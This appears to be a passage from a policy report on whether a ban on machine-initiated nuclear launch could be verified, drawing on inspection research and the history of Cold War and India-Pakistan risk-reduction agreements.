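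This evidence is fairly strong because much of it comes from officials explaining in private why they did not want inspectors. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. The cases also all concern weapons a state might build or keep, whereas a ban on machine launch concerns how a state controls weapons it is allowed to have.

Their argument still gives reasons to expect inspection to be difficult. Inspection must be more intrusive when the restricted item is small, quick to install and similar to things that remain legal, and it does more damage when other secrets are kept in the same place. Launch software in a command bunker meets all of these conditions. But a deal needs less monitoring when the temptation to cheat is weaker.

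### A numerical example

Suppose a state gains *G* by cheating if nobody sees it and loses *L* if a rival catches it. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*, and the state complies when that is zero or less, which means

*d* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose also that the agreement is worth 2 to each side, and that inspections with a detection chance of *d* expose secrets, which harms the inspected state by 6*d*. All these numbers are invented.

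| Situation | *G* | *L* | Detection needed | Cost of exposed secrets | Is a deal worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak temptation, heavy penalty | 1 | 4 | 20% | 1.2 | Yes |
| Strong temptation, light penalty | 4 | 1 | 80% | 4.8 | No |
| Weak temptation, light penalty | 1 | 1 | 50% | 3.0 | No |

No state here will accept inspections with more than a one-third chance of detecting cheating, because 6 × 1/3 is already 2. A deal therefore requires a penalty of at least twice the gain from cheating.

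Negotiators could change these results by agreeing on less intrusive inspections. If the loss from inspection were 2.5*d* instead of 6*d*, it would be only 2 even at 80 per cent detection, and the deal with the strong temptation would just break even. The INF factory sensor was an improvement of this kind. A state's own intelligence can also help detect cheating. If spies and satellites already have a 20 per cent chance of catching the state with the weak temptation and the heavy penalty, the agreement needs no inspectors.

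### Which technologies can states inspect?

In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, examined why inspection is so much more difficult and intrusive for some technologies than for others. Almost every technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Inspectors have to look harder if the military version is difficult to distinguish from the civilian one. They also see more that they don't need to see if armed forces and companies use the technology for many other things, a condition Vaynman and Volpe call high integration. They classified 24 technologies, some in more than one period, and compared the arms control that resulted.

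| | Used for a few tasks | Used for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships, combat aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel plants: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The one agreement they found there, the ban on biological weapons, has no means of verification. Satellites moved into the dead zone as they developed. In 1967 states could ban nuclear weapons from orbit without inspections, because American intelligence was confident it could recognise an orbiting bomb. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite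 weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviet side wanted to ban the US Space Shuttle as a weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe give better satellites less credit for SALT I than Coe and Vaynman do. They give more credit to a change in the missiles, which by the late 1960s stood in hardened silos and no longer resembled space rockets on a launch pad. If better sensors made SALT I possible, an AI agreement may have to wait for a way to see inside software. But if the change in the missiles made it possible, states could redesign their launch systems so that a legal one looks different from an illegal one.

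Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail because an AI system's purpose is hidden in its code and AI will be in everything. But they left communications and other supporting technologies out of their data, so applying their findings to AI in nuclear command, control and communications is an extrapolation. All the software in a nuclear command post is also military, so an inspector there would need to tell programs that can only advise from those that can launch weapons, rather than military programs from civilian ones.

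Their idea of integration is more helpful, because it separates a ban on machine launch from a rule on decision support. A program that transmits launch orders does one job in a few places, while the software that shapes a president's view of an attack is spread much more widely. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* includes in decision support conventional sensors, intelligence systems, ordinary military networks and the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. Checking all of that would mean opening much of American intelligence to Russian and Chinese inspectors, so a rule on decision support belongs in the dead zone. A ban on machine launch is closer to the case of the nuclear fuel plants, but those plants are mostly civilian, and a launch centre is among the most secret places a state has.

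For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on use instead of possession, because the effects of use are easier to observe. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it is a poor way to enforce a rule against nuclear launches.

### Six ways to check

*Declarations of doctrine* expose no secrets, but they do not reveal violations by themselves. According to Su and colleagues, each country has its own understanding of human control, so two honest declarations could describe quite different systems. A declaration is more useful if later evidence could contradict it. For example, a leaked document could disprove the claim that no software can send a launch order unless two people act, but it is hard to think of one that would disprove a promise to keep human judgment "central".

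*Descriptions of launch procedure* would have to cover who receives a warning, who may authorise a launch, what each person does by hand and what happens if the leaders are dead. A rival could compare the description with its own intelligence and ask about any differences. It would also learn which people and links to attack, such as the duty officers in Perimeter's bunker, though a government can leave out locations, timings and codes. The United States has already disclosed a good deal about its warning calls and the president's codes, so it evidently considers some detail safe to release.

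*Observed exercises* would let foreign officers watch a crew carry out a simulated launch. They could confirm that people act at the points where the host says they do. They would not see a second route that bypasses the crew, because no host would demonstrate one. They also could not easily tell whether the crew was exercising any judgment. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases from recent fighting in which officers approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds. An observer in the room would have seen a human in the loop each time. Exercises would also show a rival how fast the crews work and how they communicate. Advance notice of exercises would expose less, and the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends updating the arrangements for notifying other states of those that involve autonomous systems. Notice could prevent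 a false alarm but would rarely reveal a violation.

*Physical barriers* look more promising. If a person has to close a switch by hand and no electronic route bypasses it, an inspector can check the switch without reading any code. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls the underlying principle "non-self-execution", meaning that a model's output cannot trigger an action directly. Such a barrier would make a legal launcher look different from an illegal one, much as silos did for missiles. But every route by which an order can reach a weapon would need one, and technicians could rewire it after the visit unless seals revealed the tampering. The wiring of a launch centre would also be useful to a saboteur. The host could cover everything except the switch, but inspectors could not then rule out a bypass under the cover. Even a working barrier only ensures that a person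 acts, and a frightened officer may still follow the recommendation on the screen.

*Tests on isolated equipment* would involve running a copy of the software on a computer with no outside connections, feeding it a simulated attack and seeing whether it issued a launch order by itself. This would catch an obvious violation in that copy, but the deployed version might be different. The program could also have a hidden mode that only certain inputs activate. If one in 10,000 possible inputs did so, 1,000 random tests would find it less than 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), and a designer who wanted to hide it would choose a much rarer trigger. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests that states first agree on what to share for inspection, including code, training data, logs and a model's weights (the numbers it has learned),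 with some privacy protection. Sharing these for warning software would be dangerous, because a rival who knows what the program counts as an attack can plan one that it will miss.

*Intelligence and whistleblowers* do not need the host's consent, and they can reveal plans and orders that no inspector would see. Saddam's son-in-law exposed much of Iraq's hidden biological program when he defected after a family quarrel, and defectors also exposed the Soviet one. Insiders provided most of what is publicly known about Perimeter. Such revelations depend on luck and often come years late, but the chance of exposure grows over time because an automated launch system needs designers, testers and crews for as long as it exists. If spies and insiders had a 5 per cent chance of exposing it each year, they would have a 23 per cent chance over five years (1 − 0.95⁵), which is more than the 20 per cent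 needed in the most favourable case above.

Relying on insiders to report violations is more likely to expose American cheating than Russian or Chinese cheating, because an American whistleblower can go to Congress or the press, while a Russian or Chinese one has far fewer places to turn. A government that learns of a violation may also keep quiet to protect its source, leaving the violator unpunished.

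### What research on AI agreements offers

Most recent work on verifying AI agreements deals with a different danger, which is that a state might secretly develop an extremely powerful general model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, covers rules on large-scale development and deployment. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore considers counting the chips in person and re-running some of their work to confirm that the chips did what their owner declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that inspectors could visit data centres now but could not monitor them continuously. The strictest form of auditing, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

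These methods would not detect a machine launcher, because it needs very little computing power. Soviet engineers built Perimeter with the electronics of the early 1980s. Its logic requires no trained model and would run on an ordinary processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips. That scope is reasonable for its purpose, but it excludes consumer graphics chips and the ordinary processors that a launch program would probably use.

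Re-running the work would be no easier to apply to nuclear systems, because inspectors would need the original inputs, which in a warning system are secret sensor data. Help Net Security also suggests monitoring the computing power that each country devotes to military AI. That might reveal a large new military model, but the same model could be used legally by an analyst or illegally in a launch circuit. Inspectors would need to know what the model is connected to, which training records do not show.

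Some of the less technical ideas carry over better. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including whistleblowers, code reviews and ordinary intelligence work, though it warns that some are not ready for use. AI might also help inspectors analyse what they collect. But War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that better analysis finds more violations and also extracts more secrets from the same evidence. In the example, better analysis would raise *d* but might also raise the 6.

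### Is an unverifiable rule worthless?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If so, a rule that nobody can check restrains only honest governments. In the example, these sceptics would set *L* low. Some supporters of AI agreements assume much the same. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. In the example, the deal failed with a penalty of only 1, even when the temptation was weak.

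An unverifiable rule might also do harm. A government wrongly accused of automating its launch system could clear itself only by showing its accuser how the system works. Iraq was in a similar position, because it could not prove its innocence without endangering its leader.

The opposite view is that a rule needs little verification if states gain little by breaking it. This follows from Coe and Vaynman's model, and there are good reasons to think it applies to machine launch. If political leaders will always keep the launch decision for themselves, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues, then *G* is close to zero and a treaty needs almost no detection. A secret launch machine also has limited value as a deterrent, because it can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. A state that announced its machine, as Lowther and McGiffin recommended, would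 be admitting that it had broken the treaty, although Russia's vagueness about Perimeter suggests that hints can deter too.

The sceptics' argument is weaker for a ban on automated launch than for a limit on missiles. If Russia secretly built 500 extra missiles, the United States would be worse off for having kept to the limit. But if Russia secretly automated its launch decision, the main new danger to Americans would be a Russian accident, and automating American missiles would not reduce it. This reasoning applies less to Pakistan and North Korea. Their leaders or weapons might not survive a first strike, so they are more tempted to cheat and more exposed if a rival does. For them, a 20 per cent chance of detection may well be too low.

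Verifying a ban on machine launch among the largest powers might therefore require only specific declarations, barriers that inspectors can see, and each state's own intelligence. This is a judgement about incentives and could be wrong, because nobody has measured *G* for any government.

The sceptics have a much stronger case about decision support, because states would be more tempted to cheat and inspectors would have to see a large part of the intelligence system to find a violation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also stresses how hard it is to verify limits on AI, and recommends that states manage the risks through limits they impose on themselves. Such limits may be the most a rival can expect for software that informs leaders.

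## How have hostile powers reached agreements before?

The closest precedent for a rule on AI in nuclear command is the Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. It bound each side to guard its own nuclear weapons against accidental or unauthorised use, though neither could inspect the other's safeguards. At the time, American forces were fighting North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. The agreement is one of a series that nuclear rivals have made since 1963, several of them during that war.

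| Year and agreement | Parties | State of relations | Main obligation | Verification | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963, hotline | United States, Soviet Union | Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis | Keep a direct link between the two governments | None needed | In use, with newer equipment |
| 1963, Partial Test Ban Treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Britain; now about 125 states | Brief thaw after Cuba | No nuclear explosions in the air, in space or under water | Each state's own sensors | In force; China and France never joined |
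| 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Soviet Union, Britain; now about 190 states | Vietnam War | Do not spread or acquire nuclear weapons | Inspectors in states without the weapons | In force; four nuclear-armed states outside |
| 1971, Accidents Measures Agreement | United States, Soviet Union | Vietnam War, early détente | Maintain one's own safeguards; report dangerous incidents | None | No end date |
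| 1972, Incidents at Sea Agreement | United States, Soviet Union | Vietnam War | No dangerous manoeuvres or mock attacks by warships and aircraft | None; crews see each other | No known withdrawal |
| 1972, SALT I and ABM Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | Vietnam War | Freeze missile launchers; limit missile defences | Satellites and other national means | Both ended |
| 1976 and 1977, accident agreements | France and Soviet Union; Britain and Soviet Union | Détente | Similar to 1971 | None | No known withdrawal |
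| 1987, INF Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | Improving after the scares of 1983 | Destroy all land-based missiles of intermediate range | Inspectors on site | Ended in 2019 |
| 2007, accident agreement | India, Pakistan | Peace talks, despite a train bombing that week | Similar to 1971, but only for accidents | None | Unclear since 2022 |

### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and their leaders could barely talk to each other. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. To save time, he had his last message of the crisis read out on Moscow radio.

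The United States and the Soviet Union had been proposing ways to avoid an accidental war for years before they signed the hotline memorandum in June 1963. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* traces the proposals to 1954, when the Soviet Union suggested safeguards against surprise attack. A conference of experts in 1958 was inconclusive, and in 1961 John F. Kennedy proposed measures that included observation posts at air bases and advance notice of military movements. The hotline agreement was much less demanding, since it required the two states to run a teleprinter circuit between their capitals, with no inspectors and no limits on weapons.

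According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, the United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967. Lyndon Johnson used it to assure the Soviets that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help a damaged US ship. In October 2016, Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election. Either side can still lie over the hotline, but it reduces the time leaders have to spend guessing.

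The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both said they wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to investigate suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered two or three and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. In July, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow reached agreement in ten days by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Aircraft and ground stations could detect the debris from most other tests from outside the country that had carried them out.

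Kennedy prepared the way for the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty by promising that June that the United States would not be the next to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. His promise resembles graduated reciprocation, a Cold War method in which one side takes a limited step, invites the other to match it, and goes further only if the other does. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) recommends adapting this method to AI.

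Both leaders had reasons at home to sign the treaty. American parents had learned that radioactive fallout was getting into milk, and Khrushchev was under strain from his quarrel with China and the cost of the arms race. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but both powers went on to test more weapons underground than they had in the air.

### A shared interest in keeping others out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew out of a fear shared by the United States and the Soviet Union that more countries would get nuclear weapons. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany, and for several years it refused a treaty because the United States was planning a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several allies, including West Germany. The United States dropped the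 plan in the mid-1960s, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may not pass one on, and the other members may not acquire one. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites in the states without weapons to check that nobody diverts material. The five nuclear states don't have to accept inspections. The treaty's inspections are a poor precedent for checking AI in command systems because the superpowers agreed to have other countries inspected without having to admit each other's inspectors.

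*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They contrast it with the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy while it alone had the bomb. The Soviet Union rejected that plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

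Four more states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, though American protection of allies such as West Germany and Japan is probably part of the reason.

### The agreement of 1971

The Accidents Measures Agreement began as a side issue in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, delegates found early in the talks that both sides worried about an accidental war. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The delegations set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and one on improving the hotline. Both groups had drafts by the summer of 1971, while the main talks on missiles were still unfinished.

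Richard Nixon then decided to conclude the easy agreement before the difficult one was ready. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), a directive of 4 August, authorised the American delegation to do so "without waiting for the completion of other agreements in SALT". Nixon also made it an executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law but does not need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The agreement came into force on the day it was signed.

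In Article 1, each side promises to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its existing safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. Each state alone therefore judges what its safeguards require. It need not disclose its arrangements, meet a common standard or report improvements. An American official who thought Soviet safeguards were poor could ask for consultations under Article 7, but could not demand to see anything.

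That weakness also made the article easy to accept. Hatz cites research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology requires a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Article 1 allowed two states that trusted each other very little to promise to look after their weapons without explaining how.

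The remaining duties are more specific:

- Each state must immediately report an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its weapons, and try to make the weapon harmless.
- Each must report unidentified objects on its missile-warning system, or signs of interference with that system, if they could create a risk of nuclear war.
- Each must give advance notice of a missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction.
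- In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act so as to reduce the chance of being misunderstood, and *may* send or ask for information.

On a strict reading, these duties did not require the United States to tell Moscow about the false alarm of November 1979. NORAD's screens displayed a simulated attack, but the sensors had detected no unidentified objects and nobody had interfered with them. Negotiators updating the text for AI could cover such cases by requiring notice of false warnings that come from a state's own software.

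Some of the wording in the old agreements already covers AI. An AI agent that broke into a warning network would count as interference, and a faulty program that launched a missile would surely cause an accidental use. The United States and Russia, which inherited the Soviet Union's treaty obligations, therefore have a legal duty to guard against that kind of failure, although each decides how much to do.

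The Soviet Union put its Perimeter launch system into service 14 years after signing the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement with the United States. It could have argued that a launch by the system would be neither accidental nor unauthorised, since the leadership had approved the conditions in advance. A government could make the same argument about software. A promise to prevent accidents doesn't exclude a machine that works as intended, so a ban on machine launch would need a separate clause.

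There is no good evidence that the agreement prevented a particular war. Its clearest achievement is that later negotiators built on it. In 1987 the two governments created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange notifications, and the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 8 March 1988 addressed to the President of the Conference* (1988) passed on the text to other states. A further agreement in May 1988, which Russian Life (2009) reproduces, reaffirmed the duties of 1971. It also required notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, whichever way it was heading, whereas the 1971 agreement had required notice of only some launches.

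### Washington keeps it bilateral

The agreement could have had more than two parties. After a report that France was seriously thinking of joining, Sonnenfeldt (1972) reminded his superior Henry Kissinger, in a memorandum titled *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement*, that they had kept the text "deliberately and carefully bilateral". Kissinger explained why to the American ambassador in Paris. Soviet negotiators had tried throughout the talks to word the agreement so that other states could join, and the Americans suspected that they wanted to isolate China, which was unlikely to join.

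Nixon had returned from his first visit to Beijing less than two weeks before the memorandum. He was reluctant to sponsor an agreement that would make China look like the only irresponsible nuclear power. Kissinger added that it might complicate relations with allies, who were unlikely to misread each other's accidents in the same way.

Britain had also asked about joining, and both countries eventually made their own arrangements with Moscow. The French and Soviet foreign ministers concluded theirs by exchanging identical letters on 16 July 1976, as *France-Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977) records. The main terms were again that each side would maintain its own safeguards and report dangerous accidents. France and the Soviet Union sent the letters to the Security Council, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 August 1976 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (1976), so the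 agreement was public from the start.

Britain and the Soviet Union signed a similar agreement on 10 October 1977. In 1984 a member of parliament asked how Britain and other nuclear states would tell each other about the accidental release of a weapon. The defence minister pointed to the hotline between London and Moscow and said that the 1977 agreement clarified the arrangements with the Soviet Union, but he named no such agreement with any other country (Hansard, 1984). The two governments later improved the hotline, and their treaty, FCDO's *Improvement of the Direct Communications Link* (1987), cites their duties under Article I of the 1977 agreement as a reason. Even a vague duty to maintain safeguards can help officials justify practical work.

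### India and Pakistan copy the model

India and Pakistan signed their version of the American and Soviet agreement in New Delhi on 21 February 2007, three days after bombs on a train bound for Pakistan killed nearly 70 people. Article 1 of the *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, closely follows the earlier wording, including "as it deems necessary", but covers only "accidents related to nuclear weapons" and omits unauthorised use. It might therefore not cover a launch by a rogue officer or by software that an intruder had altered. Each side must also report an accident that could spread radioactive fallout across the border or start a nuclear war.

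The 1971 agreement has no end date, but the India-Pakistan agreement lasts for five years at a time, and either party can leave on six months' notice. The two governments extended it in 2012 and again in 2017, to 2022, according to *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Pakistan had proposed the second extension only weeks before the term ran out, and that India agreed by diplomatic note. It is unclear whether they renewed the agreement in 2022.

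Relations between India and Pakistan were much worse by 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, so the 2007 agreement did not clearly apply, and a separate agreement on advance notice of tests covers only ballistic missiles. The two foreign secretaries had a hotline for such emergencies. The Indian secretary did not use it, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), an assessment by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The assessment also notes that none of the nuclear agreements between the two countries includes monitoring or a procedure for reviewing how well it works.

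In April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, Pakistan said it had the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. According to South Asian Voices (2025), it was unclear whether this included its nuclear agreements, but Pakistan still issued a warning to aircraft before a planned missile test. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) reports that in the fighting that May, the two countries fired missiles deep into each other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons.

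Despite strained ties, India and Pakistan exchanged lists in January 2026 of the nuclear sites they have promised not to attack, as they have every year since 1992, according to Outlook India's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations Lists Amid Strained Ties*. The lists are incomplete and rarely change, but the exchange has a fixed date, and a government that missed it would have to explain itself. Using the hotline, by contrast, depends on an official deciding to call the enemy in the middle of a crisis. A duty with a fixed date seems to survive hostility better than one that depends on an official's goodwill during a crisis.

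### Ships, missiles and satellites in 1972

Nixon flew to Moscow in May 1972, two weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's main port, where Soviet ships were unloading. The Soviet leaders received him anyway, and within a few days the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the SALT I interim agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* describes the two arms agreements as "negotiated in the midst of severe tensions".

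The naval agreement addressed harassment between American and Soviet ships, which both navies had come to regret. The ships shadowed each other closely, aimed their guns, and sometimes collided, as an American destroyer did with two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan in 1967. Under the agreement, captains must keep clear of the other side's formations and may not simulate attacks by pointing weapons at its ships. Both governments also promised to instruct their officers to follow the international collision rules. A later British treaty of the same kind contains the same promise (FCDO, 1987). The agreement needed no inspectors because the other ship's crew would see a violation as it happened, and naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints. Many people regard the agreement, which did not change the size of either fleet, as the most successful of the Cold War's small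 agreements.

The missile talks were harder because the two sides wanted different things. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, recalls in PIR Center (2024), published by a Russian research institute, that the United States at first sought mainly to limit missile defences. The Soviet Union wanted to limit offensive weapons, in which the Americans were far ahead. By 1971 the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly, and the United States now insisted that a deal on defences come with limits on offensive weapons.

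Kissinger broke the deadlock through secret talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 9 January 1971 he told Dobrynin that the United States would accept an agreement on defences if the Soviet Union froze new construction of land-based missiles and kept negotiating about the rest. Senior American officials did not know about the talks, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*, part of an edition of the White House tapes. The two governments announced the framework that May.

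SALT I froze the number of launchers for five years. It banned new land-based silos and allowed new submarine launchers only if a side retired older ones, but both sides could still modernise what they had, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains. The ABM Treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. Its text, the *Treaty between the USA and the USSR*, argues in the preamble that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. Each state checked compliance with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's or hide missiles from them.

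Nixon needed a success. *Nixon and Arms Control* stresses opposition to the Vietnam War and weak support in Congress for missile defence, which had survived a 1969 Senate vote only because of a tie. Trading away a system that Congress might soon refuse to fund made sense. Nixon also had more bargaining power than before. *The New Balance in Asia*, a scholarly history, finds that he expected the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing to make the Soviet leaders more manageable, and that he wanted to approach China first.

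Neither side built a national missile defence in the years that followed, but the negotiators had not limited the number of warheads per missile, and both sides added thousands of warheads.

### The INF Treaty

In the autumn of 1983, weeks after the false alarm that Petrov dismissed, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. When new American missiles arrived in Europe that November, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range forces.

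Four years later the two governments agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons and more on economic reform. Reports of Soviet fear in 1983 had shaken Ronald Reagan, who by 1987 also needed to recover from the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. Gorbachev made the decisive move in February 1987, when he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for limits on Reagan's missile-defence programme. He had already dropped his demand to count British and French weapons.

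The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also accepted inspectors on Soviet territory, including a permanent team outside a missile factory. The total ban made the inspectors' work easier, because a single banned missile would prove a violation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

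### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Most of these agreements followed a *recent scare*. The Cuban missile crisis led directly to the hotline, collisions at sea led to the naval agreement, and the Indian-Pakistani military standoff of 2001–02 led to the dialogue that produced the agreement of 2007. But many scares have produced no agreement. The United States had five false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and it made no new agreement on them with the Soviet Union for years, largely because the Soviets had invaded Afghanistan in between. India and Pakistan have made no new nuclear agreement since the stray missile of 2022. A scare seems to help only if leaders are willing to talk soon afterwards.

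No publicly known nuclear crisis has come from an AI error. Advocates of an agreement can therefore point only to old false alarms and simulated wars, which don't frighten a president the way the Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy. The dialogue on nuclear risk that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in Shenzhen could create an opening for talks without such a crisis.

Rough parity matters less than negotiators often suppose. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and the test ban in 1963, when the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union, by outside estimates, had about 4,200. That ratio of nearly seven to one was more unequal than the current ratio between the American and Chinese stockpiles, which is about six to one. Parity mattered much more for SALT I, which froze the number of launchers. A rule about conduct should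 be closer to the hotline than to SALT I.

The question of parity in AI could make broader rules harder to agree on. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would be. Their reasoning is sound for limits on advanced models, which a state that was behind might see as another Baruch Plan. It applies less to a ban on machine launch, because a state can comply without leading in AI.

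The successful negotiators also kept the subject narrow. They left underground tests out of the test ban, separated accidents from the rest of SALT, and eventually took intermediate missiles out of the dispute over missile defence. A ban on machine launch is narrow enough to fit this pattern. But the history suggests that a narrow agreement can shift activity to what it leaves out. Testing moved underground after 1963, and the competition moved from launchers to warheads after 1972. If states are barred from automating the launch, their engineers may put more effort into automating the steps just before it, which could leave the officers in the loop with less to do.

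On *checking without intrusion*, the American and Soviet deals in the table that predate the INF Treaty let each superpower check the other only from outside, or not at all. The test ban and SALT I worked because the negotiators chose to limit things that aircraft and satellites could detect. Satellites cannot detect launch software, so an AI agreement cannot copy those deals. It would have to resemble Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, in which the parties accepted a duty they could not check. They did so because neither expected to gain much by neglecting it. The INF inspections are a less useful model, since Gorbachev was unusually willing to admit inspectors, and they were looking for large metal objects rather than software.

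The condition that AI meets least well may be *a reason at home to sign*. Voters cared about Kennedy's test ban because fallout was getting into milk, and Nixon and Reagan both wanted a foreign success at an awkward time. Software in a command bunker affects nobody's daily life. Donald Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping, and he could present a signed text as something his predecessor did not achieve. But he has also promised to keep America's lead in AI, and his officials treat international control as a threat to it. Xi faces no voters, so he would more likely sign to look responsible abroad or to protect China from an American accident. Trump could at least avoid needing 67 votes in the Senate by using an executive agreement, as Nixon did.

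These conditions come from a handful of successes, and no agreement met all of them, so we can't use them to estimate the odds of agreement. But the successes do weaken the claim that rivals must become friendlier before they can make a binding agreement. Hostility mostly caused delay. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 put off the start of SALT by more than a year, and the Stimson Center describes a similar stalemate between India and Pakistan after their fighting in 1999 and the standoff that followed. Each time, the governments returned to the subject once they had some other reason to talk.

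### From a few parties to many

Nearly all of these agreements began between two or three states, and most stayed that way. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs. Only four are publicly known to have made an accident agreement of the 1971 type: the Soviet Union (now Russia) with each of the United States, France and Britain, and India with Pakistan. None includes China. If states tried to cover AI in the same way, they would need 32 more agreements, some between governments that do not recognise each other, and the definitions could differ in every one.

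The test ban spread faster because the three negotiating powers wrote it for others to join. Article III opened it to every state, and governments could sign in Washington, London or Moscow, so a state could join through a friendly capital even if one of the other two did not recognise it. About a hundred had signed within roughly two months. Most of them had no nuclear weapons and gave up very little. The three founders kept a veto over amendments. France and China, whose behaviour would have changed most, refused to join and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

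The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much more of the states that joined, so they bargained. After the superpowers presented identical drafts in 1967, governments without nuclear weapons obtained a right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and regular conferences to review progress, the latest in 2026. They also limited the treaty to an initial 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. The General Assembly commended the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in 1970, after the three sponsors and 40 other states had ratified it.

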